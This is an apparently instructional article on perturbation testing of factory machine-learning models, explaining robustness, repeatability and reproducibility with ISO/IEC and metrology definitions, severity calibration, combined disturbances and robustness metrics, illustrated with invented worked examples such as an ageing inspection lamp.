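# Perturbation-based robustness testing of industrial AI models and measures of the reproducibility of their outputs

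## What robustness, repeatability and reproducibility mean for a factory model

Manufacturers use machine-learning models, programs that derive their rules from example data, to inspect products, estimate quantities, predict breakdowns and guide robots. Engineers usually judge such a model on a test set, a collection of examples that they keep out of training and whose correct answers they already know. In production, the model then receives inputs unlike any in the test set, because lamps dim, lenses gather oil mist, thermocouples drift, and someone nudges a camera while cleaning it. Engineers can use perturbation testing to find out the effects of such changes beforehand. The tester alters the model's inputs in a controlled way, normally without changing the correct answer, and measures how far the outputs or error rates move. Each alteration is called a perturbation, and its strength is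 called its severity, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the strongest change that plant staff consider realistic).

Four common kinds of factory model differ in what goes in and what comes out:

- An image inspection model takes a picture of a part and returns a defect score, which a threshold turns into accept or reject.
- A soft sensor takes readings that are cheap to collect, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and returns an estimate of a quantity that is slow or costly to measure directly.
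- A forecasting model for maintenance takes a history of vibration, temperature or motor current and returns a prediction of the machine's condition, for instance the hours left before a bearing fails.
- A robot vision model takes a camera or depth image and returns the identity, position and orientation of an object, so that the robot can pick it up.

### A good test score and an ageing lamp

In an invented example, a station checks machined housings for scratches. Its test set holds 1,000 parts, 950 good and 50 scratched, all photographed during a new lamp's first week of use. The model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the station rejects any part that scores 0.50 or above. It rejects 48 of the 50 scratched parts, a detection rate of 96%, and 10 of the good ones. It therefore classifies 988 of the 1,000 parts correctly, an accuracy of 98.8%. These figures describe the model's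 clean performance, which is its performance on unperturbed test data.

A year later the lamp gives a fifth less light. Scratches glint less against the metal, and the scores fall. Twelve scratched parts that used to score just above 0.50 would now score below it, and the station would accept them. Escapes, meaning defective parts that the station accepts, rise from 2 to 14, and the detection rate is now 36 in 50, or 72%. False rejects, meaning good parts that the station rejects, drop from 10 to 5 because the other five now also score below 0.50. The share of correct verdicts is 98.1%, less than one point lower than before, so anyone monitoring only that figure could miss the sevenfold rise in escapes.

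The model and the parts are unchanged. The dimmer light is a capture shift, a change in how the camera takes the picture. Each of the 17 altered verdicts is a flip, and the parts that flipped had thin margins, meaning their scores were close to the threshold. A drop of 0.10 flips a part that scored 0.55 but not one that scored 0.90.

A soft sensor's failure can be harder to notice, because it has no threshold at which a verdict visibly changes. Suppose a soft sensor estimates the moisture of a dried powder, and its estimate falls by 0.3 percentage points for every 1 °C increase in the inlet thermocouple's reading. If the thermocouple drifts upwards by 2 °C, every estimate is 0.6 points too low, and the powder is wetter than the operators believe. The model still gets the same excellent score on its test set, because that data was collected before the drift.

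### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a joint series on these matters, numbered 24029. Its overview, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines a system as robust if it can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". The definition mainly concerns changes in the input data, but it is deliberately broad enough to include hardware failure.

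No one can test a model under "any circumstances". The part on mathematical proof, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), limits the claim of robustness to a domain, which is the set of possible inputs defined by attributes of the environment. One of its examples, for a system that captures faces, specifies a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and how much of the face must be visible. For the housings, the model's domain of use would be a list of part numbers and surface finishes, with permitted ranges for lamp brightness and camera distance. A claim of robustness has no definite meaning unless it comes with such a list.

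Conditions can also leave the domain when the mix of familiar inputs changes, which is easy to overlook. The draft third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), on statistical methods, treats such a change as a robustness concern. Its example is a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women but used with speakers who are 80% men. A change in product mix has the same effect in a factory. If a model is right on 99% of one variant and 93% of another, its overall accuracy is 96% when the line runs them equally and 94.2% when four parts in five are of the harder variant, even though the images are as good as before.

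The same draft distinguishes performance, which is how well a system does in typical conditions, from robustness, which is how well it maintains that performance in unusual ones. A robustness figure alone can therefore mislead. A model whose score falls from 70% to 69% in dim light loses less than one whose score falls from 98% to 92%, but it performs worse in both normal and dim light.

Stability is a narrower idea, which the 2023 standard defines as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. The 2025 draft defines it as an ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations, which is more useful to a tester because someone has to name the perturbation. The scratch model kept 983 of its 1,000 verdicts under the dimmer lamp. Stability doesn't measure whether those verdicts were right. The model missed two scratched parts under both the new lamp and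 the old one, and both verdicts count as stable, while five of the 17 verdicts that changed corrected an earlier mistake.

Robustness testing also assumes that the answer should stay the same when the input is perturbed. ISO/IEC recommend stability criteria for decisions such as classification, where someone can establish the expected answer over the whole domain. If blurring an image hides a scratch completely, the model's answer should no longer be expected to stay the same, because a person looking at the image would pass the part too.

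Sensitivity is how much a model's output varies when its inputs change, and ISO/IEC consider it especially suited to models that return a number. The soft sensor's sensitivity is 0.3 points per degree. Its estimate should change when the air gets hotter, but sensitivity becomes a problem when the thermocouple's reading changes and the air temperature does not. A note beneath the 2023 definition describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative, which contradicts the definition and looks like a drafting error. Statisticians also use "sensitivity" for the share of defects a test catches, but "detection rate" is a safer name for that.

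Both properties can be local or global. A local claim applies to one sample, for example that a particular picture keeps its label under any rotation of up to five degrees, and does not guarantee the same for other pictures. A global claim covers every possible input and is much harder to specify when the inputs are pixels, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

### Accuracy and precision in two trades

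Eight international organisations maintain the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), the official dictionary of the science of measurement, through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's entry *[VIM3] 2.13 measurement accuracy*, from the current third edition, defines accuracy as the closeness of agreement between a measured value and a true value of the quantity being measured. The committee adds that accuracy is not a quantity and has no numerical value, so a gauge can be called more accurate than another if its errors are smaller, but it can't be called 98.8% accurate.

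Trueness, in JCGM's entry *[VIM3] 2.14 measurement trueness*, is how close the average of infinitely many repeated measurements comes to a reference value, so only systematic error reduces it. Precision, in JCGM's entry *[VIM3] 2.15 measurement precision*, is how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree with one another, and metrologists usually express it as a standard deviation. Suppose the soft sensor with the drifted thermocouple produces ten estimates for one batch that scatter by 0.05 points around a value 0.6 points too low. Its precision is good but its trueness is poor, so it is not accurate.

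Machine-learning engineers use "accuracy" and "precision" for figures calculated from counts on a dataset. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) gives as a typical claim that a new model reaches 97.8% accuracy on a dataset where the best earlier one reached 96.2%. Accuracy here is the share of answers that are right, and precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. With the new lamp, the scratch model rejected 58 parts, of which 48 had scratches, a precision of 83%. With the old lamp, it rejected 41, of which 36 had scratches, and its precision rose to 88%. An engineer could truthfully report that precision had improved, but a metrologist would take this to mean that repeated measurements now scattered less. Neither would learn from the precision figure that escapes had risen from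 2 to 14.

The deeper difference between metrology and machine learning is what each compares a result with. *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing* (Lanza, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metrological accuracy, which concerns closeness to a true physical value, from machine-learning metrics, which quantify performance on a dataset. The dataset's labels, which may come from a laboratory analyser or an experienced inspector, have errors of their own. If the analyser reads 0.3 points too high, a soft sensor trained and tested on its readings will reproduce the bias and score well for doing so. The review also gives an example from turbine blade manufacturing, where machine-learning software from Hexagon cut the mean deviation in pore measurements from 188 to 36 micrometres. Because this result is in physical units, an engineer can compare it with a tolerance, which is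 not possible with 97.8%.

Accept-or-reject verdicts fit the vocabulary badly, because a verdict has no magnitude and so no standard deviation. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a ballot in April 2026, has a new chapter on such "nominal" properties, with terms for examining them and for the uncertainty of an examination. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a November 2025 workshop on AI and measurement uncertainty concluded that metrologists and the AI community need a shared terminology.

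In the VIM, repeatability and reproducibility are both kinds of precision and differ only in which measurement conditions stay fixed. Repeatability is precision under the conditions in JCGM's entry *[VIM3] 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short time. JCGM's entry *[VIM3] 2.25 measurement reproducibility* covers precision under reproducibility conditions. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a French teaching page, describes these as including different locations and operators. It also describes a middle case, intermediate precision, for one location over a long period in which calibrations, operators and measuring systems may change. Intermediate precision applies to a single inspection station whose lamp ages and is then replaced. All three describe how closely results agree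 with each other, so a station can do well on all three and still give wrong results.

### Four questions that people call reproducibility

"Are the results reproducible?" can mean at least four things in a plant, and each calls for a different experiment.

The narrowest question is whether the same file gives the same output. To test this, an engineer stores one picture, runs it through the frozen model twice and compares the scores. A model is deterministic if identical inputs always give identical outputs. Determinism concerns only the computation, and a change of hardware or arithmetic can make the outputs differ.

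Repeatability in the metrologist's sense is tested by taking the part out of its fixture, putting it back and photographing it again. ISO/IEC give the example of medical scans, where several images of one patient are never identical because the patient shifts, the light in the room changes or processing adds noise. A deterministic model gives the same stored file the same score on every run, but it may well score each new image differently. The effect on the verdict depends on how far the part's average score is from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and re-imaging produces normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.03. A part whose average score is 0.52 will then land on the wrong side about one time in four. For a part averaging 0.62, the chance is roughly 3 in 100,000.

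Engineers at a plant with several lines will also want to know whether another station gives the same results and, after an update, whether the new model gives the same results as the old one. These are questions of reproducibility in the strict sense, because something in the measuring system has changed. Lanza and colleagues note that the VIM's concept of a measurement model can include a learned model, so retraining plausibly counts as such a change. They also warn that minor software updates or small shifts in sensor calibration can alter results. Churn is the share of cases on which two versions disagree, and it can occur even when both are equally accurate. For example, two versions that are each right on 988 of the same 1,000 parts make 12 mistakes each, and if they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 24 parts.

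Repeatability can also be a property of the test, meaning that a customer or an auditor could rerun it and get the same figures. Some early robotics studies treated accuracy and repeatability as properties of the robot, but *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) applies them to the testing procedure. It calls a procedure repeatable if different parties who test the same robot under similar conditions arrive at almost identical, and accurate, estimates of its performance. Many machine-learning engineers would call this reproducibility, so it is wise to ask which is meant. Getting the same figures depends partly on record-keeping, and Lanza and colleagues ask for version control of data, code and experimental settings. It also depends on the method. According to ISO/IEC's 2021 overview, statistical measures on a specified dataset are reproducible, whereas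 field trials and other empirical methods may not be, because they can include subjective judgement.

Robustness, repeatability and reproducibility do not imply one another, and none of them shows that a model's outputs are correct. The table groups deterministic models by their outputs for scratched parts under a new lamp and as the light fades.

| | Verdicts stay the same as the lamp dims | Verdicts change as the lamp dims |
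|---|---|---|
| **Catches scratched parts under a new lamp** | Robust to this perturbation | Deterministic and fragile: 48 of 50 caught, then 36 |
| **Misses scratched parts under a new lamp** | Consistent and wrong: the same scratches escape every time | Wrong at the start, and unpredictable afterwards |

Tests of agreement cannot detect a model that belongs in the lower left cell. An extreme case is a model that accepts every part. It is deterministic, no perturbation can change its output, every station that runs it will agree with every other, and any auditor will get the same figures. On the housings it would score 95% accuracy without detecting any scratches.

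## Choosing the perturbations and how strong to make them

The result of a perturbation test depends heavily on which disturbances the tester picks and how strong they are. Anyone who chooses strengths arbitrarily can make almost any model look sturdy or hopeless. A sound plan takes five steps, in this order:

1. Describe the domain of use, meaning the range of products, equipment and conditions in which the plant intends to use the model.
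2. List everything that can disturb the model's input there.
3. Turn each disturbance into a function that takes a clean input and a severity and returns a perturbed input.
4. Calibrate the severity against plant records, so that 1 really is the strongest change staff consider realistic.
5. Freeze the plan before anyone runs the model on perturbed data.

### The domain and the list of disturbances

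Much of this procedure comes from the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3. For the scratch station, the domain might include three part numbers, two surface finishes, lamp brightness from 0.85 to 1.10 times nominal, and camera distances of 395 to 405 mm from the part.

Sensor models need the same kind of description. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) suggest either setting an acceptable range for each sensor by hand or fitting a smooth density to the training data and using its outer edge as the boundary. Separate ranges are easy to read, but they allow combinations of readings that the process never produces, such as full flow with the pump barely turning. A fitted density excludes those combinations, but it is based on the conditions the plant has run in so far, and next year's conditions may cover a wider range.

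The draft describes two ways to get from the domain to a list of disturbances. The top-down way is to divide up the intended domain. For a car, ISO/IEC split environmental conditions into weather, lighting and road conditions. For an inspection station, the equivalent might be lamp, air, part surface and camera. A checklist helps with this. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) used CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,470 ways a computer vision process can go wrong, sorted by where the interference happens and what it changes. The paper kept the 954 entries relevant to changes in an image. One of these entries concerns the camera's focus and leads to defocus blur as a perturbation.

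The bottom-up route starts with failures and other disturbances observed in the field, and it can reveal categories nobody had thought of. Engineers might notice that false rejects cluster on Monday mornings and trace them to condensation on a cold lens. ISO/IEC recommend working top-down at inception, when there are no failures to study, and adjusting the list bottom-up as the system develops. A plant needs both routes, partly because its failure records cover false rejects better than missed defects. Someone usually rechecks a rejected part, but a defective part that passes inspection may be discovered months later at a customer or not at all.

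This could all change, because the standard is still a draft. It went out for national comment in early 2026, and the Greek enquiry on the ISO draft ran from 2 February to 27 March. ISO's catalogue lists it as "under development" at the "close of voting" stage, which the Serbian listing dates to 28 April 2026. StandICT.eu also lists it as a draft international standard.

### From a disturbance to test data

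A perturbation function should change only one thing. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a robustness test for household robots, each perturbation alters its target factor and leaves the task, objects and instructions unchanged. Writing even a simple function requires some physics. To imitate a lamp at 85% brightness, the tester multiplies the light reaching each pixel by 0.85. But many cameras store pixel values on a curved scale, commonly close to the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so multiplying the stored values by 0.85 imitates a lamp at about 70% brightness.

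ISO/IEC distinguish three types of dataset for such tests, which differ in how closely the disturbed data correspond to the undisturbed data.

| Type of data | Contents | Example for the scratch station |
|---|---|---|
| Common set | Ordinary data representative of the domain, which the tester then perturbs by software | The 1,000 test pictures, darkened by a function |
| Matched pairs | Two versions of each case that differ only in the disturbance | Each housing photographed under a new lamp and again, without moving it, under an old one |
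| Contrasting sets | Two separate collections, one normal and one disturbed | Pictures from the lamp's first month and from its last |

Both pictures in a matched pair show the same part, so the tester can count flips without knowing which verdicts are right. Contrasting sets contain different parts, so the tester must label both sets and compare error rates. Contrasting sets are easy to collect if the plant archives its pictures, but other things may have changed between the two months. If the product mix also shifted, the tester cannot attribute a lower detection rate to the lamp.

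### Calibrating the lamp

Suppose the station's log for the lamp's first nine months shows brightness between 0.85 and 1.10 of nominal. Dimming and brightening can harm a model in different ways, so each gets its own severity scale. With *s* for severity and *b* for brightness relative to nominal:

- dimming: *b* = 1 − 0.15*s*
- brightening: *b* = 1 + 0.10*s*

A severity of 0.5 therefore means a brightness of 0.925 on the first scale and 1.05 on the second. The tester also continues the dimming scale past 1, down to a brightness of 0.75, which is a severity of 0.25/0.15, or 1.67. Results beyond severity 1 do not count against the model within its domain. They reveal its reserve, the distance between the edge of the logged range and the point where the model stops meeting its pass mark. Here are some invented results for the 50 scratched parts:

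| Brightness | Severity | Scratched parts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 48 |
| 0.925 | 0.50 | 47 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 46 |
| 0.80 | 1.33 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 1.67 | 22 |

If the plant requires 45 catches, the model passes throughout the logged range of dimming and fails between 0.85 and 0.80. The tester repeats the test in steps of 0.01 and finds that the model last passes at 0.83, which leaves a reserve of 0.02 below the logged range. A lamp that fades steadily from 1.00 to 0.85 in nine months will use up that reserve in about five more weeks. After a year it will be at 0.80, where the station misses 14 scratched parts. If the tester had not extended the test to 0.75, the plant would know that the model passes in the logged range but not how much further the lamp can dim before the model fails.

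The log itself needs checking, because one extreme reading may come from a faulty light meter, and nine months of data contain no lamp older than nine months. Where no log exists, people can set the limit by eye. For *PerturbationDrive*, a tool for testing driver assistance, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) had three assessors independently strengthen each effect until a person could no longer tell from the image how to drive. They set the maximum just below the agreed point and divided the range into five equal levels. This method finds the point at which people can no longer read the image, which may be far beyond anything that happens in a particular factory.

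Intermediate levels are worth testing because harm does not always grow steadily with severity. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a camera model's error rose consistently with severity for 32 of 42 perturbations. For the others, the error sometimes stayed nearly flat, in one case fell as severity increased, and in two cases peaked at intermediate severities. Testing only the strongest setting would have missed those two peaks.

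Different disturbances with the same severity are not physically equal in size, and *RoboCasa-Shift* treats its levels only as a ranking within each factor. On a scale calibrated from plant records, a severity of 1 for both the lamp and a thermocouple means only that each disturbance is at the edge of what is considered realistic for the plant.

### Comparing simulated disturbances with real ones

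A simulation can have the correct severity and still not resemble the real disturbance. If the plant has even a few dozen pictures from an old lamp, the tester can compare them with the artificially darkened ones. Windmann and colleagues recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each test scenario lies from the training data. The tester can also use these measures to compare a simulated disturbance with a real one.

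The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein distance both compare two samples of pictures on a single feature, such as average grey value. For each sample, a cumulative curve gives the share of pictures at or below each value. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, so it runs from 0 for identical samples to 1 for samples that do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance, in its simplest form, is the area between the curves. It equals the average distance the values of one sample would have to move to turn it into the other, and it has the units of the feature.

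Suppose five pictures taken under the old lamp have average grey values of 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108.

| Compared with the old lamp | Grey values | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good simulation | 101, 103, 105, 107, 109 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Simulation that is too weak | 110, 112, 114, 116, 118 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean pictures | 118, 120, 122, 124, 126 | 1 | 18 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the same for the weak simulation as for no simulation, since neither sample overlaps with the real one. The Wasserstein distance shows that the weak simulation closed nearly half the gap. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic has no units, so a tester can use it to rank features measured in degrees alongside features measured in bar. To do this with Wasserstein distances, the tester first has to rescale them, for example by dividing each one by the feature's standard deviation.

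The distance between two batches of real old-lamp pictures from different days is a useful yardstick. If the simulated pictures are no further from either batch than the batches are from each other, the simulation is as close as ordinary variation allows, at least on that feature. The significance test that usually accompanies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is less helpful, because with tens of thousands of readings even trivial differences become significant. The test also assumes that readings are independent, but successive values from one sensor are not.

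Used this way, both measures compare one feature at a time. If the real lamp fails on its left side, a function that darkens the whole picture evenly can match the average grey value and still misrepresent the fault. Comparing the left and right halves separately would reveal the error. In a sensor test, comparing the difference between two neighbouring thermocouples would reveal a similar error.

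A simulated perturbation should affect the model as the real one does. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found that, for models trained on street scenes, average performance on artificially corrupted images correlated very strongly with performance on images of real adverse conditions, although individual corruptions represented real conditions less faithfully. A correlation across models supports choosing the better of two models but doesn't predict how many scratches either will miss, so the paper's conclusion that there is no need to capture real images goes too far for a factory. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, the guide to an open toolkit for simulating camera effects, recommends presenting such results as signs of potential sensitivity and then collecting real data for the conditions that caused the largest drops in performance.

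### When a perturbation changes the right answer

A perturbed input is a fair test only if the tester still knows the right answer, which is no longer the case when blur hides a scratch. With sensor data, the right answer can depend on what caused the change. An extra 2 °C in the dryer's recorded inlet temperature looks the same whether the thermocouple has drifted or the air is hotter, so the plan should state the physical cause of each perturbation alongside the function that generates it.

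For images, the most direct check is to show the perturbed pictures to people who have not seen the originals. Hu and colleagues did this with about 2,000 participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. They tested eight kinds of image change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each kind and five people per image. The researchers scored each alteration from 0, for no visible harm, towards 1, using a measure of how much visual information survives. They then found the score at which people performed significantly worse than on the originals. A model should handle any change up to that score.

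The limits varied widely. People tolerated defocus blur up to a score of 0.98 but random colour changes only up to 0.48. For contrast, the limit was 0.77 on one collection of photographs and 0.63 on another with much lower resolution. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against reusing a limit on a different kind of image. A car often fills much of the frame and stays recognisable under heavy blur, but a scratch may be only two pixels wide and could disappear. A plant therefore has to measure the limits again with its own inspectors and defects.

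A calculation can first screen out images in which the defect is no longer visible. For example, if a long scratch is two pixels wide and 40 grey levels brighter than the metal, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of four pixels reduces its peak to about 8 levels above the background. If the camera's noise and the grain of the metal vary by as much, no inspector could be expected to find the scratch. Automatic filters of this kind also need checking. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared automated validators with human judges, who decided whether generated images had kept their labels.

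Pictures blurred beyond recognition should be kept for a separate test of whether the station detects that its images are unusable. If the lens really gets that blurred, the station will let the scratched housing through. Better training can't prevent this, because the information is missing from the picture. However, ISO/IEC's draft also accepts organisational measures as a way of achieving robustness, such as detecting the disturbance and handing over to an operator.

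### Disturbances in combination

ISO/IEC's draft asks for each perturbation separately, whenever possible, and then for "meaningful combinations" of them. Single tests are easier to interpret, but they can miss the worst trouble. Suppose the tester of the scratch station tries dim light and slight blur, alone and together, and counts the scratched parts caught out of 50:

| | Sharp image | Blurred image |
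|---|---|---|
| **Nominal light** | 48 | 45 |
| **Dim light** | 46 | 30 |

Dimming alone reduces the number of catches by two and blur alone reduces it by three, so someone who had tested them separately would expect 43 catches with both. The station makes only 30, and the 13 missing catches are the interaction, the part of the joint effect beyond the sum of the separate effects. The threshold alone can produce an interaction. If dimming and blur each lower a score by 0.10, a scratched part that scored 0.65 is still caught under either one, at 0.55, but falls to 0.45 under both and is missed.

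Testers of image classifiers have used such pairs for some years. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2022), for instance, combined rotation with two kinds of noise. The general method is a factorial experiment, which combines every level of each factor with every level of all the others. An analyst then fits an equation with a term for each factor and a term for each product of factors. For the table above it is

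catches = 48 − 2 × dim − 3 × blur − 13 × dim × blur,

where "dim" and "blur" are 1 when the disturbance is present and 0 otherwise. One-at-a-time testing never sets both to 1, so it provides no data for the last term.

Manufacturing has a large worked case. Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, built a testbed around aerosol jet printing, a process that prints electronic circuits with a fine mist of ink. The models judged from flow, current, nozzle position and vibration whether a circuit would conform. Starting from 95 real samples, the researchers simulated five machines and ran the models on a cloud server and five small computers of the Raspberry Pi class. They varied seven factors:

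- the share of failed or contaminated sensors (0, 10 or 20%), whose signals they replaced with constants or trends
- the level of random noise in the signals (two levels)
- the shift in the distribution of the inputs (none, low or high)
- the ratio of nonconforming to conforming samples (40/60, 25/75 or 10/90)
- the number of models, out of three, forced to give the same answer for every sample
- the number of small computers switched off (0, 1 or 2)
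- the number of small computers with overloaded network connections (0, 1 or 2)

Six factors with three levels and one with two make 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 scenarios. With five computing tasks in each, the experiment had 7,290 tasks. Changing one factor at a time would have covered only 14 scenarios. A fractional factorial design, which tests a chosen subset of the scenarios, falls between these two approaches. An equation with all main effects and pairwise interactions for these factors has 86 coefficients, so somewhat more than 86 well-chosen scenarios could be enough to estimate them all, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

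Wang, Jin and Kang (2025) analyzed data from this testbed in *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System*. They first excluded computer and network failures, because any such failure stopped the system completely. They were concerned that hazards produce extreme results, a few of which can dominate an ordinary least-squares fit. Their method, DPD-Lasso, fits the equation, gives each observation a weight proportional to exp(−*αr*²/2*σ*²), and refits until the estimates converge. Here *r* is the observation's distance from the fitted value, *σ* is the typical distance, and *α* controls how sharply the method reduces the weight of outliers. With *α* = 1, an observation three *σ* from the fit gets about 1% of the weight of one exactly on it. The lasso penalty pushes the coefficients of unimportant factors to zero.

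In simulations with up to 10% of the data corrupted, the ordinary lasso deteriorated sharply while DPD-Lasso stayed accurate. On clean data, however, DPD-Lasso kept more irrelevant variables than the ordinary lasso. Wang and colleagues also trained the models on a random 70% of the 14,901 testbed observations and predicted the rest, repeating this 100 times. DPD-Lasso predicted both the computing time and the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, with smaller errors than the ordinary lasso and another outlier-resistant method.

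The study is more useful as a guide to designing such an experiment than to finding interactions. Its 20 predictors represent individual factors, with no product terms, and the paper reports prediction errors rather than how much each hazard or combination reduces performance. Down-weighting outliers is also risky in robustness testing. If two hazards together make a model collapse, an equation without product terms cannot fit the collapse, and the method may treat the tester's most important finding as contamination. An analyst who uses the method should include product terms and inspect each scenario that receives a very low weight.

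Plant staff can narrow the choice of combinations by identifying which perturbations occur together. Oil mist both dims and blurs the image, and an old lamp and a dirty lens tend to coincide at the end of a maintenance interval. These pairs are worth testing before any that have never occurred together at the plant.

### Freezing the plan

The plan now lists the domain, the perturbation functions with their physical causes, the severity levels, the combinations and the test data. It also needs the pass marks, which ISO/IEC's draft requires before the assessment, with written reasons. The severity levels also need to be fixed before testing, because a tester who has seen the model fail at a brightness of 0.86 will be tempted to set the realistic limit at 0.87.

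*RoboCasa-Shift* audited its severity levels on a small fixed set of scenes, checking by calculation and by eye that each level was visibly stronger than the one before. The audit did not run any robot controller, so a controller's success or failure could not influence the levels. A plant can do the same with a few dozen pictures and an inspector. The frozen plan should also include the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine what random noise a function adds. The tool that Leonhard and colleagues built records these seeds automatically. If testing then uncovers an unlisted disturbance, the tester adds it to a new version of the plan and keeps the results from the old one.

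## Choosing the robustness metric and the pass mark

A finished test produces a grid of results, one for each disturbance at each severity. Someone then has to use the grid to decide whether to approve a model or which of two models to choose. The choice of metric can reverse that decision, so the metric belongs in the frozen plan along with the severities.

### The common metrics

Let *P*(*s*) be the model's performance at severity *s*, for example its detection rate, so *P*(0) is its clean performance. Let *E*(*s*) be its error at severity *s*, for example the share of scratched parts it misses. The model's decision for an input *x* is *f*(*x*), and *x*(*s*) is that input perturbed at severity *s*.

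| Metric | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | *P*(0) − *P*(*s*) | How many points does the disturbance cost? |
| Performance ratio | *P*(*s*) / *P*(0) | What share of the clean performance is left? |
| Area under the severity curve | ∫ *P*(*s*) d*s*, from 0 to 1 | How good is the model on average if all severities are equally common? |
| Corruption error | Σ *E*(*s*) / Σ *E*(*s*) of a baseline model | Does it make more or fewer errors than a known model? |
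| Flip rate | changed decisions / comparisons | How often does the verdict change? |
| Worst case | lowest *P*(*s*) over all disturbances and severities | How bad do the results get within the tested range? |
| Smallest decision-changing perturbation | smallest *s* for which *f*(*x*(*s*)) ≠ *f*(*x*) | How much disturbance can this one part take before its verdict changes? |

Even the drop and the ratio depend on what *P* measures. When the aged lamp cut the scratch station's detection rate from 96% to 72%, the drop was 24 points and the ratio 0.75. Overall accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.1%, a drop of 0.7 points and a ratio of 0.99. Engineers who work with error rates usually divide the clean figure by the perturbed one, so that 1 still means no harm. The station's miss rate rose from 4% to 28%, so that ratio is 0.14. All three ratios describe the same lamp and the same parts, so a specification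 that demands "a robustness of at least 0.9" is ambiguous unless it names the underlying measure.

### Two models and two winners

The area under the severity curve takes in the whole range of severities. Suppose a plant has tested two models at five severities:

| Severity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

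With equally spaced severities, the tester can approximate the area by adding half the first score, the three middle scores and half the last, and multiplying the sum by the spacing:

- A: 0.25 × (0.49 + 0.96 + 0.90 + 0.78 + 0.30) = 0.858
- B: 0.25 × (0.46 + 0.91 + 0.90 + 0.88 + 0.425) = 0.894

B scores higher in this calculation, which gives the middle severities a weight of 25% each and the two ends 12.5% each, as if the line usually ran in poor conditions. Suppose the plant's records put 80% of production at severity 0, 15% at 0.25, 4% at 0.5, 1% at 0.75 and almost none at severity 1. Weighted by those frequencies, A scores 0.972 and B scores 0.917. If the scores are detection rates, A misses about 28 of every 1,000 defective parts and B misses about 83.

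B would beat A on a frequency-weighted average only if harsh conditions were common. On a line that ran only at severities 0 and 1, B would beat A if more than 19% of production took place at severity 1.

The area also depends on which strength the tester chose as the top of the severity scale. If the plant had set severity 1 at half that strength, only the first three columns would count, and the areas would be 0.95 for A and 0.91 for B. A frequency-weighted average doesn't have this problem, because relabelling the severities doesn't change how often each condition occurs.

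It does have a different one, because bad conditions tend to come in runs. One per cent of a year's production may be the three or four days before a lamp change, when A lets through 22% of the defective parts, perhaps all to one customer. A plant that cannot accept this should also set a minimum score for every severity. If the minimum is 0.85, B exactly meets it and A fails at severities 0.75 and 1. Neither model is better in every respect, so the plant has to decide whether it cares more about the yearly total or the worst week.

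### Errors relative to a baseline

Some disturbances are harder than others for any model. Fog hides more of a picture than a change in brightness does, so a plain average over disturbances mostly reflects the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, dealt with this by dividing by the errors of a reference model. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the reference. For each kind of corruption,

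corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five severities).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, and researchers usually quote it as a percentage. The baseline can be any model, so a plant could use the one now in production.

The division makes all disturbances count equally, which is not always what a plant's operators want. Suppose the production model's error rates, summed over the severities, are 0.50 for dimming and 0.10 for blur, and a candidate's are 0.40 and 0.12. The candidate's corruption errors are then 0.80 and 1.20, which average 1.00. By this measure the candidate is no improvement, although the total of its error rates is 13% lower.

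Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

relative corruption error = Σ (*E*(*s*) − *E*(0)) / Σ (*E*(*s*) − *E*(0)) of the baseline.

Relative error measures how much a model deteriorates on disturbed pictures, and it can rank models in the opposite order from corruption error. For example, a baseline model has 10% error on clean pictures and an average of 30% on disturbed ones, candidate C has 4% and 20%, and candidate D has 20% and 24%. C has the lower corruption error (0.67 against 0.80), but D has the lower relative error (0.20 against 0.80), even though C makes fewer mistakes than D on both clean and disturbed pictures.

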